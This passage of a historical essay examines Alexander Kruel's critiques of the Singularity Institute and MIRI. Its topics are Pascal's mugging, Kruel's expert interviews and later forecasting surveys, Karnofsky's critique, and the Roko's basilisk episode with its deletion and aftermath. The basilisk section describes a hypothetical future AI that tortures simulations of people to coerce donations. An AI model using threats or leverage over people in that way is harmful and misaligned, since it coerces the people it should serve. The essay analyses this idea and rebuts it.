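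Others solved the mugging by giving utility an upper and a lower limit. The worst possible outcome multiplied by a tiny probability is then a tiny number, and nobody has to pay the mugger. But such limits have drawbacks. Suppose the utility of *n* people living good lives is 1 − 1/*n*², which never exceeds 1. Ten good lives for certain are then worth 0.99, while a 90 percent chance of 3↑↑↑3 good lives, with a 10 percent chance of none, is worth only about 0.9. Somebody with these values would sacrifice almost everyone to remove a 10 percent risk to the last ten. A function that levels off later avoids this case, though similar ones may come up at larger numbers.

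Bounded utility defeats the case for working on AI risk only if the probabilities are tiny, and Kruel did not say they were. In the same thread he agreed that there was at least a 20 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity, and called the assumption of a risk reasonable. Weeks earlier he had doubted that the chance of an intelligence explosion was easily above 1 percent. The two figures are compatible only if AI can destroy humanity without an explosion, which Kruel believed it could. In 2012 he wrote that his top worry was people misusing narrow AI for research in biology and nanotechnology. The Institute did not work on that danger, so the 20 percent figure supports its case less than it seems to. Kruel objected to the elaborate predictions that people built on the risk, as when they weighed environmental charities against the future colonisation of a distant supercluster of galaxies.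 He wrote that to convince sceptics like Karnofsky, the Institute had to show that the risk was higher than they believed and that donations made a difference.

Yudkowsky rejected the comparison with the mugging. In a 2013 exchange with Karnofsky, he wrote that people working on existential risks should not argue from low probabilities of large impacts, partly because better options with medium probabilities exist. He asked who on LessWrong believed in such arguments. Karnofsky thought many readers did, and another commenter quoted a claim of "8 lives saved per dollar donated".

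That claim shows that the two sides were addressing different questions, how large the risk is and how much a donation reduces it. With seven billion people alive, saving eight lives per dollar means that each dollar lowers the risk of extinction by about one part in a billion. The risk itself may be 20 percent, as Yudkowsky's defenders would say, even if one donor's effect on it is tiny. Small effects can add up, and at this rate a million dollars would lower the risk by about 0.1 percentage points. But someone still has to give a reason to believe that a million dollars would do that, and arguments about the size of the future can't provide one.

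Kruel returned to the subject in November 2014. XiXiDu (2014), in *What do you mean by Pascal's mugging?*, presented four scenarios and asked which of them count:

- atoms and photons might matter morally, and there are a great many of them;
- cooling something almost to absolute zero might destroy the world;
- genetically modified crops might ruin the global environment;
- saying "abracadabra" might bring a wonderful future to 3↑↑↑↑3 simulated humanities.

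Kruel thought the four cases had something in common, perhaps that informed people's estimates diverge wildly, that the claims are nearly impossible to refute, or that there is little direct evidence for them. In the top answer, the user jimrandomh argued that none of the four is a Pascal's mugging as stated, because in the original the payoff grows as the probability shrinks, so the threat is never improbable enough to ignore. He is right about the original, and most arguments for the Institute do not have that structure. The features Kruel listed describe a more ordinary weakness, a shortage of evidence, which the Institute's case did have.

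Another commenter objected to an argument Kruel had quoted in the second scenario, that people can hardly give any idea less than a 1 percent chance because they are wrong about 1 percent of the time. The commenter said that, given a hundred far-fetched theories, he would be more confident that all were false than that any was true. But if each had an independent 1 percent chance, the probability that at least one was true would be 63 percent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

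### What the experts thought

In the discussion of *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving*, Alexander guessed that unfriendly AI had perhaps a 50 percent chance of destroying or seriously damaging civilisation within a few centuries. He wrote that he would feel obliged to help stop an asteroid that had even a 10 percent chance of hitting the Earth. Kruel agreed that a 50 percent chance would justify spending a large part of the world's resources. But he said that people could not make up a conjecture, give it a 50 percent probability for lack of evidence either way, and then point to the stakes.

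He had already begun to question experts. According to AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews*, he interviewed 37 people from 2011 on. He asked them to assume that no disaster would halt progress, and to give the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of AI about as good as people or better, perhaps unevenly, at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. Twenty gave full numerical answers, with medians of 2025, 2035 and 2070. He also asked for the probability of human extinction as a result of "badly done AI", by which he meant an AGI that can modify itself and is not provably safe.

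Most respondents seem to have found extinction implausible. In the sample of answers that AI Impacts quotes, Brandon Rohrer said less than 1 percent, Tim Finin said 0.001, and Pat Hayes said "Zero. The whole idea is ludicrous." Pei Wang did not think it made much sense to talk about a probability. J. Storrs Hall could imagine extinction only if a military doomsday device caused it. Michael Dyer was certain that humans would lose their dominance and thought they would survive only if their "robot masters" kept some of them around. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind whom Kruel also interviewed, ranked AI first among existential risks.

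The respondents were not a representative sample. By March 2012 Kruel had written to more than 400 people, so fewer than one in ten gave an interview. He also asked LessWrong members which researchers they were afraid of, and approached Demski because one of them had named him. Forecasts from 27 respondents were detailed enough for a data set that MIRI compiled, and AI Impacts classes ten of the 27 as AGI researchers. People who choose to work on AGI probably expect it sooner than their colleagues do. But some LessWrong readers thought that specialists in narrow AI had no particular authority on AGI. One reader suspected that experts were unworried because they did not know the theoretical work on ideal AI designs, and Kruel added a question about it. Hayes replied that he knew this work and did not think it relevant to actual AI.

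Kruel's wording was also ambiguous. Demski pointed out that self-modifying programs without a safety proof already existed and had done little harm, but that if an AI is bad enough to count as "badly done", some harm follows by definition. He assumed that Kruel meant AI at about the human level and multiplied five probabilities, including those that the AI has long-term goals, finds spare computing power on the internet and has no equals. The result was 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.00045, which he rounded up to 0.001 to allow for other scenarios. He wondered whether he had found so many factors that lower the risk only because he had been looking for them, which is also worth asking about Kruel's own lists of premises.

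Kruel later replaced the phrase "badly done AI". In the last version of the question, which Gyrodiot (2020) reproduces in *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*, Kruel asks about extinction within 100 years and describes the AI directly.

One LessWrong member approved of consulting outsiders but complained that Kruel did not understand the Institute's claims and wrote "in a style that looks crankish". The member thought Kruel's letters prejudiced the experts by presenting absurd-sounding claims without the arguments that connect them. Someone edited the project's LessWrong wiki page, *Interview series on risks from AI*, to call the project "unreflective, poorly thought-out". Kruel answered in *Talk:Interview series on risks from AI* that he had twice asked the community to improve the questions and had changed them both times. Elsewhere, he pointed out that Muehlhauser had listed the interviews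 among useful things for volunteers to do.

Kruel took more care than his critics acknowledged, but their complaint is partly justified. His first draft of a letter to Marvin Minsky explained the Institute's aims and cited its papers. The later version was short and easier to answer, but it left out most of this, so experts were judging a conclusion without being given the argument for it. The interviews are therefore good evidence that most of these people did not already share the Institute's fears, but weak evidence of what they would have thought after reading its case.

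Later surveys are much larger or more systematic. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Katja Grace and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports the Forecasting Research Institute's poll of a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction). Each asked about a different milestone.

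| Poll | Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Kruel, 2011–2012 | AI roughly as good as humans, perhaps unevenly, at science, mathematics, engineering and programming | 2035 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Machines outperform humans at every task | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters), if it happens this century |

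Kruel's milestone is the easiest to reach, so the earlier date does not show that his respondents were more optimistic about AI. Wording alone can change an answer by decades. Grace and colleagues got a median date of 2116 when they asked when machines could fully automate every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same thing. Kruel's milestone may already be close, since AI now solves hard mathematical problems, though it still needs help with many research tasks. How close depends on how much unevenness in AI's abilities one allows. Either way, the median answer of 2035, given in 2012, does not look too early.

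Expert opinion on extinction risk seems to have moved towards the Institute's view. Between 38 and 51 percent of the researchers in the 2023 survey, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The survey's sample differs too much from Kruel's for an exact comparison, and experts may be wrong in either direction. But critics can no longer argue, as Kruel did in 2010, that the people who know the field are not worried.

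### Karnofsky's critique

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky advised against donating. Like Kruel, he thought the Institute's scenario depended on more separate assumptions all being true than it appeared to. He also argued that even an AI with carefully designed Friendly goals would be extremely dangerous, and that the Institute had neglected "tool" AI, which gives people information and leaves the decisions to them. He saw few signs that the organisation was competent or making progress towards its goals. Judging the organisation's performance was a more practical test than Kruel's P6, since donors can assess how a charity is run without knowing how hard Friendly AI is.

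Muehlhauser read a draft of Karnofsky's post and accepted much of it. He wrote that its complaints were either correct, especially about the Institute's past competence, or incorrect but never clearly answered by the Institute in writing. Karnofsky counted this response in the Institute's favour, because it made improvement more likely. LessWrong readers gave Karnofsky's post 323 points, while Kruel's *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving* has 1 point and his *Should we discount extraordinary implications?* has 4. Some of the difference is due to quality, since Karnofsky's post was better organised and Kruel called his own a quick write-up. Karnofsky's position presumably also helped, since he ran GiveWell, whose advice donors followed.

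Karnofsky later became much more worried about AI. He went on to lead Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker that gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, despite strong reservations about its research, and $3.75 million in 2017.

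## The deleted Roko's basilisk post and the treatment of critics

Kruel pointed out in *Breaking the vicious cycle*, a LessWrong post from November 2014, that he was already linking to the Institute from his homepage in 2005. His criticism began only in 2010, after Yudkowsky reacted to an argument by Roko, a prolific LessWrong member who was then an intern at the Institute.

### Roko's argument

The argument relies on an unusual idea about decisions, which the prisoner's dilemma illustrates. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get $10 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect. If only one defects, he gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Causal decision theory, the standard view, counts only what an act causes. It recommends defecting, because defecting pays more whatever the other player does. But suppose a player faces an exact copy of himself. The copy will make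 the same choice, so either both get $10 or both get $1, and cooperating looks better. Yudkowsky had proposed a "timeless" decision theory that recommends cooperating in this case. Roughly, an agent following it chooses as if it were also choosing for every accurate copy or prediction of itself, including predictions made long ago.

In July 2010 Roko applied this idea to threats:

1. The Institute hoped to build a Friendly AI that acts on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", meaning what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly.
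2. People die every day that such an AI does not exist, so it would want people to build it as early as possible.
3. Donors can bring the date forward, and they would give more if they expected the AI to punish those who had given too little.
4. An AI that reasons in the timeless way might therefore adopt a policy of punishing them, because their prediction of its policy affects what they do now.

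If a donor had died in the meantime, the AI could punish a simulation of him, which many on LessWrong would regard as the same person. The threat works only on people who have thought of it, so reading the argument would put a reader in danger. For this reason it was later named the "basilisk", after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance.

Roko meant this as an objection to the Institute's plan. He wanted a design that could not use threats against people trying to reduce existential risks. When a commenter said that the prospect of torture would bring a mob with pitchforks to the Institute's gates rather than more donations, he answered that he was on the side of the mob. He also offered donors a way out. They could buy a lottery ticket and firmly commit to donating the winnings, since some version of the buyer wins if the many-worlds interpretation is true.

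The main objection is that once the AI exists, it gains nothing by punishing anyone. The donors have already given their money or kept it, and torture uses up resources. Timeless decision theory weakens this objection, since an agent that keeps its promises after getting what it wanted might also carry out its threats. But the threat can influence a donor only if he can tell it from a bluff.

Suppose that a donation is worth *B* to the AI and that punishing one person uses resources worth *c*. Let *p* be the probability that a person donates if the AI really would punish non-donors, and *q* the probability that he donates if it would not. On average, a policy of punishing non-donors gains the AI (*p* − *q*)*B* and uses resources worth (1 − *p*)*c*. Nobody in 2010 could inspect the program of an AI that did not exist, so a frightened donor would be equally frightened whether or not it would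 really punish him. Therefore *p* = *q*, and the policy uses the AI's resources without increasing expected donations.

People can also resolve to ignore all such threats, which removes the reason for making them. And a future AI might just as easily punish those who gave in. According to *Roko's basilisk*, an article on RationalWiki, Roko said in 2020 that his argument fails for this reason, as Pascal's wager does. RationalWiki is a site that debunks and often mocks what its editors consider pseudoscience.

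### The deletion

Yudkowsky replied under the post, partly in capital letters, and called Roko an idiot. He argued that a distant blackmailer has a motive only if people think about it in sufficient detail, and that they should ignore all such blackmail. Within four hours he had deleted the post and its discussion. His notice, which *Roko's basilisk* reproduces, said that the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers". He considered this a sufficient reason for the deletion even if everything in the post was false, "which is hopefully the case". He also banned the subject, and the ban lasted until October 2015.

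Roko deleted everything else he had written on the site and left. He returned briefly that December, writing that he wished he had never learned about any of these ideas and putting the probability of harm at something like 1 in 500.

In 2014 Yudkowsky wrote on Reddit that he had never thought Roko's version was correct. He said a Friendly AI would not torture people for failing to help it, and that if he had expected a design to do so, he would have built a different one. He said he was shocked that Roko had promptly published an idea he believed would get people tortured. He also feared that some variant might survive the obvious objections. He considered the post a potential information hazard, something that can do harm just by being known, and saw no benefit in reading it. He admitted that yelling at Roko had been foolish, and he called the deletion "a huge mistake".

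The explanation mostly fits what he wrote in 2010. He already doubted then that anyone, himself included, knew enough detail to be in danger. But he also wrote that Roko had potentially given superintelligences a stronger motive to do extremely evil things, and he did not say that Roko's own version was wrong. Readers who had only that comment could reasonably conclude that the argument had scared him.

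Yudkowsky's claim that the post had no benefit is harder to accept. Roko was pointing out a possible flaw in the design that the Institute then favoured, and if he was right, its staff needed to know. As an intern, he could have told them privately, which would have met Yudkowsky's complaint. But the deletion also removed the comments in which other members refuted the argument, and moderators later removed more. People worried about the basilisk therefore had fewer places to read why it fails, and the ban made the subject famous.

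Members disagreed about whether a remote possibility could justify the ban. One argued that if a post raises the chance of an AI going wrong by even a trillionth of a percent, it is almost certainly not worth keeping. Another called this silly, because nobody can assign a probability to such a thing. For seven billion people, a trillionth of a percent (10⁻¹⁴) means an expected loss of 0.00007 lives, which would hardly justify censoring anyone. The defence works only with the vast future populations that people on LessWrong often counted. With the 10⁵⁰ future lives that somebody mentioned under Roko's post, the expected loss becomes 10³⁶ lives. Kruel distrusted this sort of calculation, and Yudkowsky himself later disowned it. However, deleting one post seemed a small loss, and Yudkowsky also had the more ordinary reason that it had distressed some readers.

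The site has since hosted a post, *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, which begins with a warning that it may distress readers. Such a warning would have protected people in 2010 without deleting the replies.

### Kruel's use of the episode

In *Breaking the vicious cycle*, Kruel wrote that, as he saw it in 2010, the leader of a community had "completely freaked out over a crazy post" and then deleted every thread that mentioned it. He said other members wrote to him privately to dissuade him from bringing it up, and appealed to Yudkowsky's superior insight. Kruel wrote that this "made a lot of alarm bells ring for me".

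Kruel thought the episode showed people putting too much trust in long chains of inference. He argued in the comments on *Should we discount extraordinary implications?* in December 2011 that if *Y* follows almost certainly from a theory *X*, then *X* and *Y* together are almost as probable as *X* alone, so somebody who finds *X* reasonable can go on to *Y* and then to further conclusions without new evidence. He thought they should trust the chain only as far as the last step that had required evidence. He complained that people on LessWrong combined several reasonable theories in this way, until they were discussing whether an unfriendly AI could take control of our world through bargains with people who merely predict it.

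Kruel's warning about chains of inference is sensible, but the basilisk is a poor example of the problem. Its steps do not follow from one another with near certainty. Commenters had rejected it by finding the steps that fail, which is how Yudkowsky told Kruel to deal with conclusions he disliked. The ban is better evidence for Kruel, because Yudkowsky acted on the chance that somebody would repair an argument he considered wrong.

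In December 2011, more than a year after the deletion, the ban was still making people hesitate over ordinary technical questions. It also hampered that month's discussion, in which quantum suicide had to stand in for the basilisk. One reader said he had read "the Roko thing" and did not see how it was relevant, and he offered to keep a secret if Kruel would explain himself in a private message. Another had an idea about how an AI might handle infinite utilities but was not sure it was safe to post in public, and somebody told him not to be silly.

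Kruel also suspected that the community was shielding itself from criticism. Other members shared the suspicion, and one argued that when people censor something for the public good, others can't tell their true motives. But someone from the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, who said that some of his own work had been garbled by Roko, thought Yudkowsky's intentions were benign. He noted that Yudkowsky had knowingly accepted bad publicity for the Singularity Institute to protect readers.

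LessWrong's treatment of critics only partly supports the suspicion. Kruel attacked the Institute on the site for years, and the moderators did not stop him. Another critic thought that the Institute's staff dismissed objections whenever they doubted the person making them, and that GiveWell was far more open. But he granted that nobody had deleted his critical posts, that Vassar had written to him at length, and that another staff member had thanked him. The ban covered only one subject, and it also kept the Institute's defenders from publicly explaining why Roko was wrong.

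In 2014, Kruel complained more about the reaction to criticism than about deletions. He said he had recently called an intelligence explosion within minutes "an extraordinary claim", and people had seemed to find even this too critical. He added that this was his general perception, not an exact account. One commenter agreed that LessWrong needed critics, and said Kruel's writing had helped him see how the Institute could improve, for instance by publishing more.

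### How many people believed it

Outsiders often took the ban as proof that people on LessWrong accepted the argument. David Auerbach wrote in Slate in July 2014 that at least some members believed everything the argument required. *Roko's basilisk* compares the argument to a Pascal's wager that pushes people to give money to AI projects, but also reports that Roko wanted to change the Institute's plan.

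A survey of LessWrong readers in 2016 asked whether Roko's argument was correct. Of the 1,469 people who answered:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| No | 72 percent |
| Yes, but its conclusions do not apply for other reasons | 23 percent |
| Yes | 5 percent |

Eight of the 75 who simply said yes had also said they did not know what the basilisk was. About a fifth of respondents had at some time felt at least momentary anxiety about it, more than half of them only because they worried about everything. *Roko's basilisk* cites these figures as evidence of "non-negligible ongoing concern", but the question was whether people had *ever* been anxious. When asked whether they were worried now, 1.8 percent said yes, and another 3.7 percent said yes because they worried about everything.

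The respondents chose to take part, and the survey came six years after the deletion, so we cannot use it to determine how many people believed the argument in 2010. Some people clearly took it seriously. RationalWiki's editors wrote their article after LessWrong readers emailed them for help, and Michael Anissimov, the Institute's former advocacy director, wrote in 2013 that people were foolish not to take the idea seriously. But there is no sign that belief was ever common, or that the Institute used it to raise money. In the survey, people who accepted the argument accounted for about 5 percent of reported donations to MIRI, roughly their share of the respondents.

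Kruel was not trying to spread the fear either. RationalWiki refers worried readers to his essay *How to defeat Roko's basilisk and stop worrying*. When a commenter asked him in 2014 to stop spreading the story that LessWrong believed in the basilisk, he asked how often he was supposed to have spread it.

### The quotations page and the truce

By 2014 the quarrel had become personal. Kruel had published a page of embarrassing quotations from Yudkowsky, a "mockery index", and a post titled *The Singularity Institute: How They Brainwash You*. In *Breaking the vicious cycle* he wrote that he wanted to stop, and offered to put statements endorsed by MIRI, of any length and almost any content, at the top of any of his blog posts. He said he had never deliberately misrepresented anyone but had written most of his posts in a great hurry, so they very likely contained errors.

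Much of the discussion was about the quotations. A commenter compared the page to publishing notes that a politician had passed around at school, because Yudkowsky had written some of the material at 16. Kruel answered that only two quotations dated from before 2004, and that he had marked one of those as a view Yudkowsky no longer held. He thought that anyone who asks the public for money to save the world must expect to be quoted. That is fair, but a collection of someone's worst sentences can mislead even if all of them are recent and accurate. A doctoral student in philosophy complained that colleagues had advised him not to cite Yudkowsky because of the "crazy quotes" they found online, and that working around this had delayed him by a month or two, though he later said that part of the delay had another cause.

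Muehlhauser, then head of MIRI, was not sure MIRI wanted to add statements to Kruel's blog. He called the criticism "an uneven mix" of somewhat fair points, deliberate straw men and largely irrelevant character assassination. His example of a straw man was the claim that the intelligence explosion hypothesis is a tautology. He mostly wished Kruel were more consistently constructive, like many of MIRI's other critics.

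Kruel deleted the quotations page and a post about Yudkowsky's personality, and apologised for having been needlessly offensive. Muehlhauser thanked him. Yudkowsky offered a choice of two settlements:

- **An update.** Kruel would put a notice on all his blog posts saying that Yudkowsky was decent and honest, that selective quotation can make anybody look terrible, and that he regretted the page. Yudkowsky would then start afresh with him.
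- **A ceasefire.** Kruel would delete his site, withdraw from all related discussions and never mention MIRI or Yudkowsky again. Yudkowsky would not mention him either, and would urge others to do the same.

If Kruel did neither, Yudkowsky would feel free to describe him as somebody with a "one-sided vendetta" against MIRI.

These terms went well beyond correcting errors. They required Kruel to vouch for Yudkowsky's character as well as admit to quoting him unfairly, and the notice would have appeared even on Kruel's posts about photography and mathematics. Kruel refused to delete the site, which had existed since 2001. He estimated that much less than 1 percent of it concerned MIRI. He removed or edited many more posts, put a modified version of the notice on his "about" page, and promised to add nothing negative to future discussions. Yudkowsky said he had no time to check all this but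 would take it as a possible sign of good faith, and would not speak ill of Kruel unless something new went wrong. He also accepted a notice on the relevant posts only.

Kruel reached a separate agreement with one of his harshest opponents on the site, who promised to stop discussing him if he changed "Brainwash" to "Convince" in the title and removed some of the mockery. Another reader noticed that Kruel had replaced the names of Yudkowsky, MIRI and LessWrong with "AI risk advocates" in some posts, and thought this was worse than the original. Kruel replied that he had deleted everything offensive and kept only general posts about AI risk.

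During the negotiations, Kruel said he hesitated to delete his posts because he feared that, without links to archived copies, his opponents could go on implying that the pages had contained "all kinds of horrible things". The deletions did make such claims harder to check. Readers can no longer tell from his site whether the quotations were as recent as he said, or whether the remark about a tautology was a deliberate straw man. Much of what remains is his writing on LessWrong, where three quarters of the votes on his contributions were positive. Several members said that he was far more polite there than on his blog, so the surviving posts probably make him look more measured than he was.
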